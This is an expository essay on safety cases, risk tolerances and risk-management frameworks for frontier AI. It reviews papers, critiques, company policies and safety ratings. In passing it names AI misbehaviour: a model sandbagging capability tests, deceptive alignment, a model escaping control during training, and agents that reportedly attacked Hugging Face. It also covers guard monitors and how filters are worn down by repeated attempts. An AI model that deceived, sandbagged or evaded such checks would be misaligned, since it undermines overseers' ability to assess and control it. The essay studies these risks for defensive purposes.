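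It is hard to show that safety cases prevent accidents, because the accidents they target are rare. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners believe safety cases work. Critics such as Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argue that a good safety case is very difficult to write or review, so a poor one easily gives false comfort.

The standard example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for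 some 30 years, and had treated the work largely as a matter of writing this down. For decades, the aircraft had been at risk of fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the problem and prevented the loss.

Engineers call this kind of failure "paper safety". Professionals in an industry that knew the method well still made this mistake in the Nimrod's safety case, so learning the correct technique may not be enough for AI companies to avoid it.

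### The move to AI in 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is one of the two papers that did most to bring safety cases to frontier AI. It describes four types of argument a developer could use to justify the belief that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have earned its trust. As its models improve, a developer has to move from the first type of argument toward the last, and the evidence gets harder to find.

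Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI explained how a safety case would fit with the safety frameworks that companies had begun to publish. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. In the safety case, the company has to show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so makes this system safe enough, which includes justifying where the framework sets its capability thresholds. Few frameworks explained this, so a company that followed the suggestion would have had to supply the explanation itself.

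The idea spread quickly. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff helped write several templates and sketches. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their frameworks. Two widely read international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, took their definitions from the papers by Clymer's and Buhl's groups. Within about a year, AI researchers had become the main authorities on what a safety case for AI should be.

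### How a safety case is built

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a template for one part of a safety case, in which a developer argues that a model is unable to give serious help with cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest of the four types of argument and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so. In their notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, a *claim* is a statement about the world, *evidence* supports it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the larger claim.

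Suppose a company fears that people with ordinary computing skills could use its new model to attack a water supply. It recruits some of these "technical non-experts" and gives them access to the model. It also recruits some "cybersecurity apprentices", who are one level more skilled and have only an internet search engine. Both groups work through 40 exercises of the kind known as capture-the-flag, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The exercises are easy to mark, because a player either finds the string or doesn't. With invented results, the central part of the safety case might look like this:

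| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure |
| Argument | The exercises can stand in for a real attack, because they need the same skills |
| Narrower claim | Non-experts with the model do worse on the exercises than apprentices without it |
| Evidence | The non-experts solved 9 of the 40 exercises and the apprentices solved 16 |
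| Side-claim | The exercises and the pass mark reflect real attacks well enough |
| Evidence for the side-claim | Written opinions from security experts, and trials with people of known skill |
| Defeater | The testers may have picked exercises that the model does badly on |

The argument in the second row is a *substitution*. Nobody can test the original claim, because the company can't let volunteers attack a real waterworks, so the argument replaces it with a claim the company can test. The side-claim states what must be true for the substitution to be fair. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, and the developer writes it into the case so that somebody has to deal with it. Here the company could deal with it by asking an outside body to choose the exercises.

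Goemans and colleagues add several more defeaters. Volunteers in a study may try less hard than real criminals. A skilled attacker might build the model into an automated agent that can do more than the model can in conversation, so the company needs to test such agents separately. The testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability, since better instructions, extra tools or further training on examples can raise its score dramatically. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training partly protects against this, but it can fail if the examples are poor. The company can leave a margin for such errors by setting its limit below the apprentices' score, say at 12 exercises instead of 16.

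The fragment supports broader claims in a full safety case, which would first divide the model's risks into areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, then cyberattacks into familiar and novel kinds, and then the familiar kinds by attacker, method and target. This *decomposition* needs a side-claim that it leaves out nothing important. The developer could support that side-claim with a hazard analysis such as STPA, so safety cases and hazard analysis can work together. To keep the work manageable, Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the attacks that need the least skill from the model. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

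They offered the template as a proof of concept, not a guarantee of safety. It is also out of date, because it leaves out attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they considered too speculative in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of how far a model helps human beginners would have missed that danger. Once a model gains the dangerous capability, an inability argument no longer holds, and the developer has to make one of the harder arguments, about its safeguards or about the model's behaviour.

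### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where research on safety cases goes back decades. They reviewed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI, including research papers and company policies, and concluded that AI researchers had borrowed the name and the basic idea but too little of the practice. Their central objection concerns the argument, made by both Clymer's and Buhl's groups, that safety cases are justified for AI because safety-critical industries use them. If AI researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record no longer supports using safety cases for AI. AI researchers could still write documents arguing that a model is safe to release, but they would need another reason to expect the documents to work.

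Several of their complaints are about particular papers, and the most technical concerns the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues address familiar attacks through the tests described above, but tests can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, they offer three pieces of evidence: the company will watch for new attacks after release, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and has an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template connects this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

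Trying to write the missing argument shows why the dispute matters beyond how diagrams are drawn. The argument would have to explain why a company's watching for novel attacks means that its model poses no unacceptable risk of them. The evidence shows only that the company would notice an attack and respond, perhaps after someone had used the model to shut down a hospital. Goemans and colleagues came close to saying so. They list as defeaters that harm could happen faster than the company can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product. They left both unanswered, which would have been harder to do in an explicit argument.

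A second complaint is about Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues point out that British industries adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules, so that each company could argue from the facts of its own system and change the argument when the facts changed. They are right about the history, but a regulator with few staff and a new model to review every month might still prefer a standard argument that it knows how to check.

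They also think safety engineers would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case", which appears in a paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Safety and security have traditionally been separate fields, especially in defence. But other specialists in critical systems are less committed to keeping them separate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites British guidance on combining the two, which has the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". The guidance suits AI because much of the danger comes from people deliberately misusing models.

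The idea of "risk cases" goes back to the Nimrod review, in which Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases so that their writers would think about danger instead of setting out to prove safety. Clymer and colleagues briefly recommended that reviewers read risk cases alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

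The ministry's rejection is weak evidence against the proposal from Clymer's group, because the ministry rejected a new name for a single document, while the group wanted reviewers to read two. Their risk case is presumably a case against the system, which reviewers would weigh against the developer's case for it. AI researchers should have known that the term "risk case" was already in use, but the proposal itself deserves a better answer than it got.

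The broadest criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues use aircraft engines as a comparison. Manufacturers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, which the tests confirm. The AI papers tend to argue that a model is safe because the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release and found too little to judge it unsafe.

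The fragment about the water supply has this weakness. It would read the same whether the company had carefully removed attack software from the model's training data or added as much as it could find. A York-style safety case would record that decision, who made it and what effect it had.

AI developers have some excuse for relying on tests, because nobody can look through a trained model and explain everything it will do, whereas an engine's designers know why each part has its shape. But this makes a record of the training more useful, since the developer does know which data it used, which behaviour it rewarded and which warnings it ignored. Feakins and colleagues also suspect that the narrow focus has misled other AI researchers, such as Bowen and colleagues, who took British defence standards to mean that testing can stop once there is one compelling safety case. The Ministry of Defence's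 own guidance requires safety work for as long as the equipment is in service.

None of the research that Feakins and colleagues list in their critique had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves too fast to wait for it. The papers could still be correct, but safety engineers had one fewer chance to read them before governments and companies began to cite them.

### The York alternative

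Feakins and colleagues present their own case study using Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming safety arguments. According to evidence they cite, about three quarters of British military aircraft with safety cases relied on it by 2014. Their top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting. They place two of the many possible hazardous events beneath it. The first is that the model gives a user information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

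For each event, the diagram divides the argument by stage of the system's life. One goal states that the developer put sufficient controls in place during development, and two others cover release and the period afterwards. Each goal is linked to evidence that the York team drew from published AI safety research. A marker on the list of events shows that the writer must separately judge how confident they are that the list is complete. For deceptive alignment, the diagram leaves a choice between two published definitions, since researchers disagree about the term.

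In a second example of the reasoning behind such a diagram, the developer would first try to remove the hazard by taking dangerous knowledge about weapons out of the training data. The team thinks nobody can do this completely because there is too much data. The developer therefore also trains the model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The owner must also consider the side effects of the controls, since training on people's ratings can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

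This improves on a table of test results because it shows the order in which the developer tried things and names the person who accepted the remaining risk. But at its lowest level, the diagram again places evidence directly beneath a claim, here that the controls are "sufficient", without an argument connecting the two. A study in which a training method reduced bad behaviour in one company's models can't establish by itself that a different company's controls are sufficient for a different model. Someone still has to write that argument, which is the hardest part. Feakins and colleagues call the study a basic illustration and plan to develop it. They concede that AI developers, unlike car makers, have no settled standards from which to work out what "sufficient" requires.

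Like Mylius's trial of STPA, the case study doesn't compare its method with a rival method, so it can't show whether the York approach finds more dangers than the AI researchers' approach.

### Advice from critical systems

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reached AI researchers earlier than the York team did. They have worked for decades on assurance for critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They presented their paper at a conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024, describing themselves as outsiders to AI. Bloomfield's written work had already influenced AI researchers by then. Goemans and colleagues say his earlier templates, written mainly for autonomous vehicles, helped shape theirs.

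Bloomfield and Rushby describe the safety case as the last of eight steps. Engineers building an autopilot, for example, first describe its environment, including the weather and the ways sensors fail, and then state what the autopilot must do, such as hold its altitude. They look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the autopilot will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements. Once these steps are done, the safety case can show that they were good enough.

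Bloomfield and Rushby think AI researchers worry too much about the wrong steps. No modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to verify that a system met its requirements. In all the failures they consider, the makers had missed or misjudged a hazard when setting the requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. Identifying hazards and setting requirements is especially hard for a general-purpose AI model because it has no defined use, as Khlaaf also pointed out. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through some representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people suffer it.

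They also want safety cases to be more sceptical. They think the main dangers for writers and readers of a safety case are complacency and confirmation bias. They would have the writer record every serious doubt as a defeater, then either refute it or openly accept the risk it describes. Reviewers could also read a "counter-case", which argues that the system is unsafe. Both of them know the literature well, and their proposal is close to what Clymer and colleagues seem to have meant by a risk case.

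Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the conclusion the developer wants to draw. In the water supply example, the company found that non-experts solved 9 exercises, and it wants to conclude that the model gives them no serious help. Bloomfield and Rushby then ask how much the result should change a reader's mind, and whether it would fit the opposite conclusion just as well.

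A short calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a weak model would produce a score this low 90 times in 100. A dangerous model would usually score higher, but its testers might fail to bring out its abilities, so it would score this low 30 times in 100. The result is then three times as likely if the model is weak:

0.90 / 0.30 = 3

A reader who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 75 per cent confident that the model is weak, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the company is about to release a dangerous model. The table of claims and evidence looks equally convincing whether the probability that the model is weak is 75 per cent or 99.9 per cent. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and that a real developer would have some degree of confidence in it.

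Bloomfield and Rushby think that common AI tests, such as asking people to attack the model, give very little confidence that a system is safe, and that trying harder with the same methods won't be enough for the most dangerous systems. They would rather put a simpler, well-understood "guard" around the model to block any action outside safe limits. Engineers protect nuclear reactors this way, by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows rather than everything that happens in the core. A guard works best where checking an action is much easier than producing it. It can confirm that a reactor is below a certain temperature more easily than it can confirm that 3,000 lines of new code contain no hidden way in.

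### Replies from AI researchers

The simplest reply to this advice is that AI is different. Goemans and colleagues say that the existing literature offers a basic method but may not transfer well to frontier AI. They did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case covering every risk over a frontier model's whole life. They argue that an imperfect, partial case is still useful, because it makes developers state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated and lets others see where they disagree. The York critique supports this last point, since its sharpest objection depends on a template clear enough to show where the argument was missing.

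Feakins and colleagues accept part of the reply. They expect many of the quantitative methods from other industries to struggle with AI, including mathematical proof that software is correct, which is already hard for much simpler programs. But they deny that AI's novelty excuses companies from using the other methods. A company can keep a log of hazards, name the person who accepts a risk and start the safety case before it has trained the model, all without new science.

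Researchers at the AI Security Institute have moved some way in this direction. In a 2025 paper, Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving discuss the risk assessment that should underlie a safety case and include steps that developers can take during training. They concede that basic questions remain open, such as which notation to use, what the top claim should be and how much current training methods encourage models to deceive. Feakins and colleagues welcome this work but consider it insufficient. They object to the proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because a decision early in training may matter only in combination with one made much later. They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's culture are relevant only for weak systems. They expect such arguments to matter more for powerful systems, since a company that can't see inside a powerful model depends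 even more on the care of the people handling it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objects to safety cases on different grounds. He first argues that companies are unlikely to produce good ones when it matters. He uses "high-assurance" safety case to mean a thorough argument that the risk is very low, perhaps a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.25 per cent over the life of the company. In 2025 he estimated that, if AI overtook the best human experts within about four years, there was a less than 20 per cent chance that companies would make such a case before deploying AI of that kind. He thought they would need too long to put the necessary security in place and gather evidence about the model's aims, and he did not expect them to pause without outside pressure.

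Safety cases can be useful even if this objection is right, because trying to write one can reveal that nobody can show the system to be safe. But a company that has promised a safety case by launch day, can't honestly write one and won't postpone the launch has a strong incentive to lower the standard until the document passes. Like the Nimrod's safety case, that document would not establish that the system was safe.

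His second point is that the format distorts its users' thinking, because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start to look for reasons why it is. He would prefer them to collect evidence and report the risk they find. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is repeating a debate that safety engineers have had for years. He is repeating it, but the debate continues because the problem remains. The Nimrod's engineers also had a method that was meant to collect evidence about risk, and they used it to confirm what they already believed. The sceptical habits that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend address the problem more directly. However, a writer who is confident that the system is safe can fill in the defeaters carelessly, so they are more likely to work if somebody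 else writes them.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI took up the idea after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company did not demand full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

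OpenAI's rules apply some old lessons. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation must cover the model's training, the sealed environment that contains it and the systems that monitor it. A different member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the people running the training must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff later discover something that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company is to activate a plan for pausing the affected training runs.

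These rules address one important point in the York critique by moving the argument from release back into training. The dissent report is a small counter-case, and it deals with Greenblatt's worry better than asking people to be open-minded would. It also relies heavily on one employee, who must find the flaw in a colleague's argument while the company waits to resume an expensive training run. The veto helps if that employee can persuade a single reviewer. But every reviewer on the list is a senior OpenAI executive, so someone from outside still needs to check the reasoning, and the rules provide for auditors to have enough access to do so.

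By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it already had. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's "new processes" and adds that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then to public release. Seven weeks earlier, safety cases had still been a goal. OpenAI may have worked fast, or it may now use the term for the structured documentation that it had placed a step below a safety case in September. An engineer from York or the nuclear industry could tell whether OpenAI's documents are safety cases by reading one.

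## Setting a tolerable level of risk for AI

A safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe, and somebody has to decide what "acceptably" means. For American airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration decides. Its limit for failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely is one in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024), or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

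A limit like this is a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that a company or society decides to accept and states before anyone assesses the risk. Britain's nuclear regulator calls the risk that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly try to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

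### How risk management proceeds

Most industries manage risk in much the same steps, according to a 2005 review cited in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A hypothetical cable car company, for example, first decides to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a cabin falls. Its engineers then list the ways a cabin could fall, such as a worn rope or a sudden gust, and estimate how likely each is. If they estimate a one-in-100,000 chance per year that a gust makes a cabin fall, ten times what the company accepts, the company has to reduce that risk, perhaps by stopping the cars at a lower wind speed. It also makes one manager responsible for the wind limit and asks someone who doesn't report to that manager to check it.

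Koessler and colleagues list protection against motivated reasoning among the benefits of setting a risk limit before estimating the risk. A company that started with an estimate of one in 100,000 might decide that this was quite safe because customers were queuing on a windy Saturday and it didn't want to turn them away.

### Safety frameworks that start from capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly based on what a model can do. They set *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include a commitment to halt development if "capabilities of concern emerge" before the safeguards are ready.

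The cable car company would be doing something similar if it promised better brakes for any car that travels above a certain speed. Speed is easy to measure and faster cars are usually more dangerous, but the company still wouldn't have said how many accidents it is prepared to accept.

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared computing power, capabilities and risk as the basis for a company's limits. A company knows early how much computing power it will use to train a model, but computing power is a poor guide to danger, so the researchers would use it only to pick out models for a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, and the company can test for them. People care most directly about risk, but the researchers considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on.

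They therefore recommended using risk limits indirectly. The company sets a risk limit, writes out scenarios that lead from a model's abilities to harm, and uses them to work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. That capability becomes the everyday trigger for new safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

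Koessler and colleagues thought a risk limit would help a company spend its safety budget consistently and keep it from committing too early to particular safeguards. But they also expected a limit to give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, and how much a company should have to spend on reducing those harms. For now, they wanted risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them automatically.

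### The SaferAI framework of February 2025

Campos, Papadatos and their colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, complained that AI companies' frameworks rarely drew on the risk management literature and departed from its norms without explaining why. They worried most about the lack of a stated risk tolerance, because the risk could then rise with each more capable model while the safeguards became less adequate.

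In their framework, a company first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over some period. If the severity is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example to a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, often a model's score on a test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around them.

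The company links the two with an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The company must then bring the model's security up to a specified level, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. If it can't, it must pause development until it can.

Campos and colleagues suggest linking test scores to real-world risk by asking experts, over several rounds, which tasks a model would have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company rose by, say, 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test. The researchers admit that such links are hard to establish with current methods. For some dangers the second indicator is missing too, because by early 2025 nobody had shown how to give strong assurance that a highly capable language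 model would behave well.

They think a regulator should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation authorities do. Until a regulator does, companies should consult the public, write down the tolerance they have chosen, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

Campos and colleagues say their framework draws on nuclear power and aviation, but much of its approach to responsibility comes from banks and publicly traded companies. A named manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer challenges those decisions and must not own any of the risks, because someone responsible for a launch will feel pressure to meet the deadline. A board committee oversees them both, and internal auditors report to the board so that no manager can suppress their findings.

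Campos and colleagues want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure. A new aircraft isn't dangerous until it flies, but they think an AI model could escape its developers' control during training.

### A worked example

An invented calculation shows how a tolerance turns into a requirement for safeguards. Suppose attackers make 10 serious attempts a year to cut off a large city's water, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Experts estimate that a new AI model would raise this to 0.3 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then:

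without the model: 10 × 0.001 = 0.01

with the model: 10 × 0.003 = 0.03

added by the model: 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02

The model would add one successful attack every 50 years. The company's tolerance for added attacks is 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. The share of the added risk that may remain is

0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05

so the safeguards must stop 95 per cent of it.

The company can also start from its safeguards and work out how capable the model may be. If its best safeguards stop only 80 per cent of the added attacks, the model may add at most 0.005 attacks a year before safeguards, so it may raise the attackers' chance of success from 0.1 to at most 0.15 per cent. The company would then have to make the model less capable. Campos and colleagues think frontier AI companies are usually in this position, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and a model's capabilities are the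 main thing a company can change.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year instead of 10. The model would then add 0.2 attacks a year before safeguards. Safeguards that stop 95 per cent of them would leave 0.01 a year, ten times the tolerance, so the company would need safeguards that stop 99.5 per cent. A framework based only on capabilities would not reflect the increase in attempts, because the model and its test scores have not changed. Campos and colleagues therefore also want indicators from outside the company, such as how often criminals use language models.

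A filter that blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests reduces the risk by less than 95 per cent if attackers can keep asking. If each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. To measure how much the filter reduces the risk, the company has to test it against people who keep trying.

### Added risk and total risk

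The tolerance in the example applies to the risk the model adds. If it applied to the total risk, the city would have been ten times over the limit before the model existed. Policy researchers call the added risk, measured against some baseline, *marginal risk*. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk.

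The risk a company's model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose a competitor has already released an unprotected model that raises the attackers' chance of success to 0.3 per cent. If the baseline includes that model, the company's own model adds no risk, and the company could drop its safeguards without exceeding its tolerance. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause.

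European transport regulators also use a relative baseline, but they don't allow a new system to add more risk than the existing state of the art, so an operator can't justify its risk by comparing itself with its most careless rival. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that shifting baselines can let the total risk rise undetected. Ten companies that each keep to 0.001 added attacks a year can together add 0.01, which would double the original risk in the example.

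### How the companies score

Researchers have also used risk management practice to grade AI companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators. SaferAI started publishing its own ratings the same year. Its larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers the 12 companies that had published a safety framework, as they promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

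The assessors scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, divided into four equally weighted groups. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere was last with 8.

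| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best practices of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. For governance, that score would be 75 per cent. The organisational practices exist, but few companies have adopted more than a handful. Some of the best results came from companies with large older businesses. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills. Only G42 had a proper management risk committee. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored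 zero on internal audit.

Copying helps least with risk analysis, the group that includes the tolerance. None of the 12 companies stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Some gave only a severity. xAI named a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither said what probability of such an event it would accept, and the division in the worked example requires that number. Ten of the 12 also scored 10 per cent or less on watching for changes outside the company, such as a rise in the number of attackers.

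These scores need caution because SaferAI graded the companies against a standard it had written itself, so a low score partly reflects how little a company had taken up SaferAI's own proposals. The assessors disclose that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They call the standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also looked only for written commitments, so a careful company would score badly if it published little, and a company could score well even if it broke its promises. xAI, for instance, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

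Other raters disagree with SaferAI about some companies. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework spelled out threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases like "if deemed necessary".

SaferAI's scores also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is newer and grades a wider range of conduct, including technical research and current harms. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade, OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index's criteria differ too much from SaferAI's for a comparison to show whether the companies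 have improved. But eWeek also reports that some newer policies make a company's response to danger depend on what its competitors do, which suggests that not all of the companies have improved.

### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

The probabilities in the worked example are invented, but a real company would have to estimate them. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They work backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it, work forward from each failure to the accidents it could lead to, and assign a probability to each step. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to adopt similar methods. Nancy Leveson, whose STPA method doesn't use probabilities, believes nobody can know them for systems of this kind.

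Kroll and colleagues, who draw on her work, describe how an organisation can multiply a series of small failure probabilities, sometimes taking the manufacturer's word for them, and get a result so tiny that it stops worrying. The figures are usually valid only if somebody maintains every part properly. They write that this gives "a false sense of control".

Their example from American healthcare also shows how an indicator can mislead. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Hospitals and doctors had spent far less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had been looking out for bias but missed it because of the indicator they chose. An AI company could make the same mistake by using a test score as a proxy for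 danger.

Estimates can also differ widely within one organisation. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. Leveson's supporters can point out that the managers' figure was absurd. But the two figures also made the disagreement obvious, which it would not have been if both groups had just called the shuttle "safe".

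Supporters of numerical estimates reply that companies make an estimate even when they refuse to state it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, perhaps a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Campos and colleagues add that a company sets a tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders can read it only if it is written down. In the worked example, a company that launched with safeguards that stopped only half the added risk would be accepting 0.01 extra attacks a year if the estimates were right, even if its managers didn't know the figure.

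This reply is right about the decision, but Leveson's objection is about whether anyone knows the probability, and the reply doesn't show that anyone does. A company that has to meet a tolerance of 0.001 and can't improve its safeguards could still appear to meet it by persuading itself that attackers make 10 attempts a year instead of 100. But people who won't estimate anything still have to rank dangers. An STPA analyst who finds 40 unsafe commands and has time to fix ten will probably choose which ten by some rough idea of how likely and how bad each one is.

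Numerical estimates of risk are easier to justify for some dangers than for others. Ransomware gangs attack small companies often enough for analysts to study how they work, and an experiment can measure how much faster people write convincing fraudulent emails with a model's help. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that splits such an attack into steps, estimates how each step would go without AI, and uses test results to judge how much a model would change it. Researchers have already built nine models of cyberattacks this way. There are no comparable historical data on loss of control over an AI system, so an estimate would mostly record what the experts already believed. Companies can still publish a range and the assumptions behind it so that others can challenge them. But a low estimate that is little more than opinion is a poor reason to release a model.

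### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues went through the stages of risk management and listed the problems that frontier AI raises at each. Their group includes two contributors to the SaferAI framework and Koen Holtman, who wrote the 2020 paper on safety cultures. They sorted the problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree on the answer, those where AI doesn't fit established methods, and those where a suitable method exists but companies apply it badly. The table gives one example from each stage.

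| Stage | Unsolved question | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How can a company take account of misuse that it never intended but could foresee? | Known methods applied badly |
| Identification | How can it find dangerous events that have never happened? | Established methods don't fit |
| Analysis | How can its tests stay valid as models change and improve? | No scientific consensus |
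| Evaluation | How should it add up risks of very different kinds? | Established methods don't fit |
| Mitigation | How can it remove dangerous knowledge from a model for good? | No scientific consensus |

Safety professionals could help soonest where companies apply known methods badly. Ziosi and colleagues report, for example, that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An engineer with years of experience analysing operator error could start on that list without waiting for new research.

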